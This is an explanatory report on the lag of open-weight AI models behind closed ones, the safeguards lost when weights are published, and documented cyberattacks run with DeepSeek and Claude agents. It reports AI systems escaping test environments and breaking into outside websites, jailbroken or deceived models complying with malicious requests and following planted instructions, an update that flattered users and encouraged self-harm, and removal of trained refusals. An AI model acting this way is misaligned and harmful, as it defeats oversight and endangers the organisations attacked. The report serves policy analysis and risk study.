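Under the 5% rule, the average lag from January to May 2026 was four months. It rises to six months if the open model's main score must be higher than the closed model's. The 5% rule favors open models because one that is probably worse than a closed model can still count as level with it, so six months is closer to what most people would mean by catching up.

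Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. It put the average capability gap at about 7 points, similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In the May 2026 edition of the index, those two models are less than 3 points apart. The scale has evidently changed, so the 7 points can't be compared with the 8 points that Epoch reports for 2026.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a group of experts, estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by less than a year. DeepSeek estimated in its V4 technical report that V4-Pro trailed the leading models by three to six months.

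The Artificial Analysis index gives a slightly shorter lag for a different model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that on 17 June 2026 the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on version 4.1 of the index, and the leading open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 51. GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. Both scores predate Kimi K3.

These figures all describe the largest open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by up to a year.

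### What the US government's tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models.

CAISI first tested R1, its May 2025 update (R1-0528) and V3.1. NIST's September 2025 announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared in the announcement that "American AI dominates", which is a political reading of the results but doesn't make the measurements wrong.

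In December 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics problems (93.1% to 91.8%) but much lower on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges (40.0% to 73.5%).

The first CAISI estimate of DeepSeek's lag in months came with V4-Pro. CAISI (2026) found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. It combined results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models with a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

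probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI chose the values that best fit all the results, weighting five domains equally: cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its published scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than 90% of the time.

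GLM-5.2 did better in July. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

CAISI's cost findings reversed between V3.1 and V4. In 2025, it found that one American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average. In 2026, it found that V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4-Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more on tasks that both models solved.

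R1-0528 had much weaker safeguards than the American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

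CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of V4-Pro did not cover safeguards, but its July assessment of GLM-5.2 did. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. These results are for the model as released, with its weights unaltered.

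### The lag on cyber tasks

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, published the most detailed study of a single field, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It compares GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro with older closed models.

The first part of the study used 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. The easiest tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest suit experts with more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

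The second part used simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In one, The Last Ones, the model has to complete a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model for cyber work even when it was new.

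UK AISI summarises its findings as a lag of four to seven months. GLM-5.2's lag was within that range on both kinds of test. V4-Pro's was within it on the short tasks but exceeded seven months on The Last Ones.

The institute treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also warns against applying its results beyond cyber tasks or assuming that open models will soon match the jump in cyber capability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

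Kimi K3 was released that July and still fell well short of the top closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a multi-step cyberattack test, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

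The agencies also had K3 build exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for about half the flaws. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The agencies didn't give the lag in months and called the assessment preliminary, since they could run only a few tests before Moonshot published the weights. Moonshot later published them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

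Other cyber estimates are similar. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, which measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete, estimated that the earlier GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind.

The security firms Graphistry and Semgrep reached a more favourable result, finding GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack, so a model can match its rivals at that and still fall behind in a 32-step attack.

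The K3 comparison also exaggerates the difference for ordinary users, because the agencies switched off some safeguards to measure the American models' full capability, while customers get those models with the safeguards on.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement about V4-Pro comes from the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's reported results, the model was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months older. CAISI also ran tests that DeepSeek had not reported, and V4-Pro did much worse on some of these, including two whose questions are not public.

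| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |

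One explanation is that developers tune their models to public benchmarks, or that benchmark questions end up in the training data. Epoch suspects that open-weight developers tune more aggressively than closed ones, which would make its four-month estimate of the gap too short. GLM-5.2 fits this pattern. Z.ai placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, below the older Opus 4.6.

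But the public tests in the table are also easier. A test can't show a larger difference when GPT-5.5 gets everything right and V4-Pro gets 97%. On CAISI's hardest set of hacking challenges, which is public, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4-Pro an estimated 32%. Difficulty therefore probably accounts for part of the gap, but CAISI's results can't show how much.

Tasks with many steps also tend to widen the gap, as in UK AISI's study. A model with a 99% chance of completing each step has a 72% chance of finishing a 32-step task, while one with a 95% chance per step has only a 19% chance of finishing. UK AISI could not tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan.

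The amount of computing allowed per task can matter more than the choice of model. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* found that GPT-5.3-Codex had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failed tasks with a higher limit of 10 million tokens, that task length rose to 10.5 hours. They estimate that the task length models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so raising the limit had the same effect as about ten months of progress.

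A comparison at equal cost would favour open models. UK AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at a cyber range cost $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so one attempt with Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 70 with V4-Pro. But more attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds.

### How a change of scoring reversed an open-weight lead

The scoring method can change the result even when the models and tasks stay the same. In CTI-REALM, a model reads a report on a cyberattack, searches computer logs for traces of it, and writes a rule to detect similar attacks. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 open-weight and 7 closed models on 50 of these tasks in October 2026, then rescored four of the five stages.

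For two stages, the new scoring turned an open-weight lead into a closed one:

| Median score | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying attack techniques, original scoring | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Identifying attack techniques, new scoring | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Querying the logs, original scoring | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Querying the logs, new scoring | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The original scoring gave credit for naming the right technique anywhere in the output, including the written-out reasoning, and did not penalise wrong guesses. The new scoring counts only the techniques a model lists in the rule it submits. The difference was large for OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, possibly because they return their reasoning encrypted, so the original scoring couldn't credit techniques named there.

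For queries, a model originally passed if any two different searches returned data. The new scoring checks whether the model tested the search it submitted. One of the GPT-5.6 models went from passing 52% of tasks to 100%.

The medians describe typical models, and the open-weight group includes several small ones. The best open and closed models scored within 0.04 of each other at every rescored stage. The new scoring did not change the benchmark's overall score, on which an open model, GLM-5.3-flash, ranked highest at 0.74. The best closed model, xAI's Grok 4.6, scored 0.71. A second run of GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.70, so the two are effectively tied, but the open model's run cost $2 and Grok's cost $28.

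Garg and colleagues also found that the benchmark's limit of 70 messages per task had lowered some models' scores. DeepSeek's V4-Flash reached the limit on 12 of the 50 tasks and scored zero on each, even for stages it had already passed. With a higher limit, its overall score rose from 0.51 to 0.62.

On this kind of work, the best open models did not measurably lag behind the closed models tested. But the comparison did not include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show that open models had reached the frontier.

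### Capability that closed developers hold back

All these estimates use release dates, but a closed developer may have a model for months before it sells access. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out seven and a half months after o3's release and more than eleven months after its announcement. The eleven-month figure is approximate because the version OpenAI released may have differed from the one it announced.

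Epoch says its estimate of the lag may be too low because closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Open-weight developers also finish their models some time before release, which offsets part of the error. If closed developers began waiting longer to release models, the measured lag would shrink even though the gap in capability between the laboratories had stayed the same.

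### Is the lag shrinking?

The lag probably fell sharply between 2023 and early 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, no open model matched GPT-4 for more than a year, until Llama 3.1 405B did. DeepSeek's R1 came only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, but did not fully match it.

Since then the evidence has been mixed. UK AISI estimated that open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind on cyber tasks. By mid-2026, its estimate had fallen to four to seven months. CAISI's results imply a fall from eight months for V4-Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but these are only two models, released less than two months apart. Epoch's general estimate rose slightly, from three months to four, and its cyber estimate in October was at the upper end of UK AISI's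 range. These changes are small compared with the differences between methods, so the lag was probably roughly stable during 2026.

Even if the time lag stays constant, the capability gap can grow if the frontier advances faster. The lag itself would grow if closed developers increased their computing power faster than open-weight developers, or if open-weight developers had relied heavily on distillation and lost access to closed models' outputs.

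The lag would also grow if developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models, regardless of how capable those models were. Meta, once the leading open-weight developer, released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. Muse Spark scores 155.1 on Epoch's index, a level that Opus 4.6 had passed only two months earlier. If Meta had published the weights, the lag would have fallen to about two months.

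Alibaba has since held back its newest large model, and DeepSeek now reviews its most capable models more strictly before publishing their weights. Releasing these models would shorten the lag most.

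## What does a developer lose control of when it publishes weights?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up every safeguard that depends on its own servers, including account rules, monitoring, filters and the power to withdraw the model. The only safeguards left are those trained into the weights, and others can change much of that training by training the model further. Few people own the hardware to run the largest models, but many organisations can afford to rent it.

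### Which safeguards survive a download?

| Safeguard | Model hosted by its developer | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Account rules | The developer can check identities and close accounts | Users need no account with the developer |
| Usage monitoring | The developer can look for patterns of misuse | The developer can't observe use |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs block harmful requests and answers | Users can switch off any filters supplied with the model |
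| Trained refusals | Part of the weights | Still present, but further training can remove them |
| Updates | Reach every user at once | Reach only users who install them |
| Withdrawal | The developer stops the service | Existing copies keep working |

Once someone downloads the weights, the only safeguards that remain are the refusals trained into the model, and these are fragile. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite evidence that even training on harmless, commonly used data can erode refusals, so users can also weaken them by accident. The safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, which makes the GLM models.

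Users also jailbreak hosted models, and some developers' paid fine-tuning services have let customers override refusals. But the developer of a hosted model can close those accounts and fix the flaw.

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can apply their own account rules and filters. DeepSeek can't require them to, since the MIT licence sets no conditions on use. Stricter licences are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited military use.

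### Why a release can't be undone

In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for every user. It could not have done the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

In September 2026, DeepSeek retired V4-Flash from its service and announced that V4.1-Flash would answer all requests for V4-Pro until V4.1-Pro was ready. Anyone with a copy of V4-Pro could keep using it. Even the preview weights, which DeepSeek replaced in August, remain available.

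Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model's files. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this significantly hinders many casual malicious users, but a motivated person can still find a copy if someone has stored the files or uploaded them elsewhere. Removal therefore works best before many people have downloaded the model.

Hosting sites also have to find the altered versions. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of variants whose makers have deliberately removed the safeguards.

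A developer can publish the weights of a closed model at any time, but can't reverse the decision afterwards. Waiting therefore keeps both options open, though people who would have used the weights in the meantime have to go without them.

### Who can run V4-Pro?

Whoever runs V4-Pro must keep all 1.6 trillion parameters in memory. The final version's files take up about 893 gigabytes. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a set-up guide, recommends a server with eight high-end chips, such as Nvidia's H200 or B300. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, but the guide limits texts to 800,000 tokens to leave room for the cache. Eight of the older H100s have 640 gigabytes, which is too little to hold the model.

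Renting is much easier than buying. Spheron's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-NVFP4 GPU Requirements*, a vendor's price calculator, lists eight B300s at about $60 an hour, or roughly $1,400 a day or $10,000 a week. Prices vary between vendors, so these figures are rough.

V4-Flash needs far less memory. Thunder Compute, a cloud company, puts its weights at 129 to 167 gigabytes, depending on how precisely the files store each number, and says the model fits on a single B200. It also fits on two H200s, which rent for less than $10 an hour, according to Codersera's *DeepSeek V4 VRAM & GPU Requirements* (2026). The larger V4.1-Flash needs considerably more memory despite its name.

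A private copy of V4-Pro is expensive for one person because most of its capacity goes unused. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* puts the cost of serving the model at $0.30 per million tokens when many users share the chips and each receives 50 tokens a second. The test used eight tokens of input for every token of output. At the same speed and ratio, a lone user would process about 1.6 million tokens an hour. On a server that costs $60 an hour, that comes to about $37 per million tokens, over 100 times as much. A user who wants to avoid a hosting company's oversight has to pay this premium or settle for a smaller model.

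Running V4-Pro on one server takes a single command with 15 settings, which a user can copy from the vLLM guide. An experienced system administrator could probably do this without training in machine learning. Spreading the model over several servers is much harder.

Altering a model of this size takes more skill and computing power than running it, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But they warn that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download.

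Hardware therefore prevents someone with only a home computer from running V4-Pro, but it doesn't stop a university group, a small company or a criminal gang with $10,000 to spend. A person at home can still run much smaller, less capable models.

### What users gain from the same openness

The lack of central control also makes open weights useful. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) tested 25 models, 22 of them open-weight, partly because a company can change a hosted model without notice and make later comparisons unreliable. For example, a researcher who sent the same questions to DeepSeek's hosted "V4-Pro" before and after the September change would have tested two different models, while one who had downloaded the weights could have repeated the experiment exactly.

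Some safety research requires the weights because it examines how a model produces its answers. Outsiders can also use the weights to check a developer's claims about a model and look for faults the developer missed. Casper and colleagues note that R1's release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Outsiders can check less when the developer keeps its training data private, as DeepSeek does.

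A hospital or government agency can run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep confidential records there. For a model as large as V4-Pro, only organisations that can afford the server have this privacy. Others have to send their data to a hosting company, though they can choose one they trust.

Competition between hosting companies also lowers prices. Other companies have at times charged less than DeepSeek to run DeepSeek's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*. Customers can also switch hosts when one fails. DeepSeek's servers were unreachable for about five hours in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*, but an outage like that doesn't affect copies running elsewhere. Anthropic has cut off Chinese-owned companies, but a developer can't do that to users who run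 downloaded weights.

Critics reply that a developer could provide some of these benefits with less risk by giving vetted researchers full access to the weights without publishing them. Advocates answer that the developer would then choose who scrutinizes it, and that vetted access would not lower prices or help users whom the developer excludes. Vetted access works best for safety research and is least useful to those who want independence from a supplier.

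The two sides also disagree about computer security. Advocates argue that defenders can adapt open models and run them on their own systems, without waiting for a closed developer's permission. Zhang (2026) objects in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to guard every route. The paper cites early polling of experts that suggests attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term.

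### Marginal risk and its weak point

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024 that people judge open models by their marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what is possible with existing models and tools. A model that gives dangerous instructions adds little risk if a search engine gives the same ones.

The idea of marginal risk soon became influential. In July 2024, before R1's release, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It also recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and respond as they improved, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right standard.

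Its weakness appears when developers apply it to one release after another. If R₀ is the risk before any of the releases and Rₙ the risk after the nth, then:

marginal risk of release n = Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁

total added by N releases = R_N − R₀

If each release raised a novice's chance of completing some dangerous task by 2 percentage points, ten releases would raise it by 20 points, even though every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

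Advocates can answer that withholding a model achieves little once an equivalent is public, and that no developer should be blamed for its rivals' earlier releases. This argument is good for a model that only matches existing ones, but weaker for one that goes slightly further, because its release becomes part of the next developer's baseline.

Under DeepSeek's policy of December 2026, stricter review begins at the level of the strongest existing open-weight model, so each stronger release by a rival raises the threshold for review. A separate condition for models at the global frontier limits this problem but doesn't remove it, because that frontier also moves.

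Developers also have to decide what to include in the baseline when they assess the risk of an open model. An open model may add risk even if it is no more capable than a closed one, because the closed model comes with monitoring and filters. Zhang notes that comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

A sensible remedy is to compare a new model both with the models available today and with those available at a fixed date in the past. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release. They would also account for society's defences. The same model adds less risk, for example, if companies that make DNA to order screen their customers better.

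### What can a developer build in before release?

Filtering the training data is the most promising protection, because later training can't bring back knowledge the model never acquired. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of the pre-training text in several stages, trained models on what was left, and tested whether further training could restore the missing knowledge.

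The models contained much less knowledge of the filtered topics and were hard to retrain on them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, according to Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien. At V3's scale, 1% would have cost about $53,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes data filtering as up to ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added after training.

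But the filter also discarded many harmless documents. Tse and colleagues report no loss of performance on unrelated tasks, though a filtered model may still be worse at legitimate biology. The filtered model could also answer dangerous questions when the prompt included the relevant information, for example from a textbook or scientific paper, so filtering protects least against someone who already knows where to find that information.

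Filtering has had mixed results on other models. OpenAI's researchers found one form of it ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work better for a whole scientific field than for a narrow topic or a general tendency such as rudeness. It may do little to prevent cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A developer may not discover that its filter failed until after a long and expensive training run.

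Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a finished model's safeguards harder to remove. Outside testers have repeatedly defeated these methods with much less effort than their inventors reported. The methods that hold up better tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. At present, such training can only delay a determined attacker.

A developer can also release a model in stages. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This lets a developer find problems while it can still fix them or cancel publication, but the earlier stages offer no protection once the weights are public.

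Pre-release tests are more useful if they specify the kind of attacker. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model might be of little help to a state laboratory that already has experts but of great help to a skilled programmer who knows no biology. Developers of open models also need to test altered versions, since attackers may modify the model. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published such tests before release.

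Even good tests can miss a danger. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

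## Has open-weight release spread dangerous capability?

Open-weight models can now carry out much of a cyberattack, and attackers have used them against real organisations. It is much less clear whether publishing the weights has caused harm that would not have happened otherwise, because many of the same attackers also use closed models. For biology, the best public evidence is a set of written tests and one laboratory trial, all from 2025.

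Whether open-weight release has spread dangerous capability involves three claims that need different evidence. Tests can show whether open models are capable of dangerous work. To show that malicious people use them, investigators need records from attackers' computers, victims' networks or the companies that host models. To show that open weights have added harm, they have to compare the damage with what the same people would have done using closed models, ordinary software and their own skills, which nobody can observe directly.

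### What can open models do in cyberattacks?

Open models' capability for cyberattacks is well established. In the government tests described earlier, they trailed the best closed models but could still carry out much of a simulated attack, and Kimi K3 once completed a whole one. An attacker doesn't need the best model if the target has weak defences.

The journalists Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that K3 had also broken out of a test environment run by UK AISI. Unlike some American models in the incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that summer, it did not then try to break into other companies' websites. Researchers said at the time that the test showed K3 lacked cybersecurity controls.

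The incident is weak evidence of K3's capability, because an escape depends on how secure the test environment is as well as how skilled the model is. It also wasn't misuse, since no attacker was involved. It matters here mainly because Moonshot can't correct such behaviour in copies of K3 that other people run.

Some Chinese developers have begun to reduce their models' cyberattack capability before release. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model, Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and recent Alibaba models are weaker at attack and better at defence. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that leaving attack material out of the training data was cost-effective but "not perfect".

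### The DeepSeek campaign of October 2026

The most detailed public case of malicious use comes from the American security company CrowdStrike. Its *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on 29 October, described attacks by a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda. The group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

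Vapor Panda used ARTEX, an open-source program made for testing an organisation's own security. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, ARTEX is a harness, meaning software that gives a language model tools, a shared record of findings and a planner that divides the work among several agents. The user chooses which model to connect. Vapor Panda mostly used DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

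CrowdStrike could describe the campaign in such detail because the attackers were careless. The single server that controlled their agents at times exposed their tools, their files on targets and transcripts of the agents' work to the internet. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company recovered some of the transcripts, and notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the main press account cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

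The transcripts are good evidence of how the attackers used the models, since they record both the instructions and the agents' actions. The attackers' identity is CrowdStrike's own judgement, and the company sells protection against such attacks. The head of Greece's national cybersecurity authority has since confirmed that a known Chinese group attacked the foreign ministry, which partly supports that judgement. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* connects that attack with Vapor Panda, but CrowdStrike did not name the Greek body in its report.

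### What did the model contribute?

The agents did most of the routine work and tried another approach when one failed. A human operator chose the targets, gave instructions in Chinese at important points and, in the Greek case, supplied data from earlier leaks that the agents needed to get in. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's conclusion that this probably let one operator use more techniques against more targets than "would be feasible through manual operations".

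Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a person typing commands typically issues up to 40 an hour, but that with ARTEX the number could exceed 1,500. Successful attacks may not rise as much, because agents also issue many commands that fail, and the extra traffic makes the agents easier to notice.

In one intrusion, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens, which would cost about $420 at the $0.30 per million tokens that SemiAnalysis estimated for serving V4-Pro. The cost could be far lower if most of that input was repeated text, for which DeepSeek charges very low rates. A state espionage group could afford a model that cost ten times as much, so a low price probably matters more to criminals.

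Experts disagree about how skilled the attackers were. Meyers described Vapor Panda as already sophisticated, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. Rohit Nambiar, of Google's threat intelligence group, called the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers, iTnews reports. If Meyers is right, DeepSeek gave a capable group greater reach, whereas on Nambiar's account it may have let unskilled attackers do something that used to require experts. CrowdStrike has tracked the group since 2021, which makes Meyers's description more convincing.

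### How much damage did it do?

CrowdStrike confirmed in its report that the attackers had gained access to nine organisations, installed malicious software and continued to work inside their networks. It later told CyberScoop that about 140 targets, or 70%, had confirmed breaches or signs of a successful intrusion, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence in the evidence for some of these.

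The smaller number is a minimum, and the larger one includes breaches that may not have happened. Even the minimum is serious because of who the victims were. CrowdStrike reported extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a likely breach at a third, and another at an interior ministry in the Middle East. Most of the damage from espionage comes from what the attackers read or copied, and CrowdStrike has not estimated its value.

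### Other cases from 2025 and 2026

An early example is LameHug, malicious software that Ukraine's computer emergency team described in July 2025. Once installed, it sent requests to an open-weight Qwen model and ran the commands the model returned. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* links it to the Russian group APT28 and quotes a researcher who called the operation "fairly primitive", because the attackers had scripted every decision themselves. The software used Qwen through Hugging Face's hosted service rather than on the attackers' own machines, so Hugging Face could in principle have blocked their access.

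By mid-2026, attackers were giving models much more of the work. CrowdStrike found four groups that had used models to run attacks between May and August, according to an earlier Bot Mutiny article summarising WIRED's reporting. One group compromised at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina, and others broke into government systems in Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The groups mostly used versions of Claude and sometimes DeepSeek, and they almost always chose older models over the newest ones. Meyers said that the groups exploited common, preventable weaknesses and used no new methods.

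The best evidence about which models attackers prefer comes from a Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) alert of 13 November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI examined attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX and found that Chinese models were the most common, with DeepSeek's Flash models dominant. The FBI attributed this to the models' capability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards.

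iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists several attacks that involved ARTEX. Apart from the Vapor Panda campaign, the largest were:

| Attacker | Targets | Models named | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, a China-aligned group | Customers of ConnectWise, a software company | None | At least 162 customer systems compromised |
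| A Chinese-speaking attacker | Three South Korean banks | Claude, used alongside ARTEX | Personal data of about 67,000 people |
| A South Korean gang | More than 90 organisations | None | About 8.2 million stolen records |

The first row shows how easily such figures are inflated. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the ConnectWise attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports only attempted sign-ins to that many. The security company Huntress found that the attackers had compromised 162.

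The table also shows why DeepSeek can't be blamed for everything done with ARTEX. The program also works with Claude, GPT, GLM and Kimi, so its presence in an attack doesn't identify the model. Microsoft has since found Chinese and North Korean state groups using ARTEX, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*. This shows how widely the tool has spread, but not which models the groups used.

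The same caution applies to a claim by TeamT5, a Taiwanese research company, that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), a machine-written database entry, attributes the increase to DeepSeek. But TeamT5's researchers could not always tell which model a group had used, according to OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*. The groups may also have had other reasons to attack more often.

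Even with these doubts, malicious use of DeepSeek's models is beyond reasonable dispute. CrowdStrike and the FBI both found it by examining attackers' systems. The models' weights are public, but the attackers may not always have used downloaded copies. One of the four groups used a model listed as "DeepSeek Chat", the name of a model on DeepSeek's hosted service. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Vapor Panda may have run its model on its own hardware, but nobody has confirmed this.

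If an attacker used DeepSeek's service, publishing the weights made no difference to that attack, and DeepSeek could have closed the account. Weak refusals and low prices would have attracted attackers just as much in a closed model.

### What did monitoring catch when attackers used Claude?

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, and it carried out 80% to 90% of the operation on its own, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. SOCRadar's *Rise of the AI-Driven Espionage Engine* notes that only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

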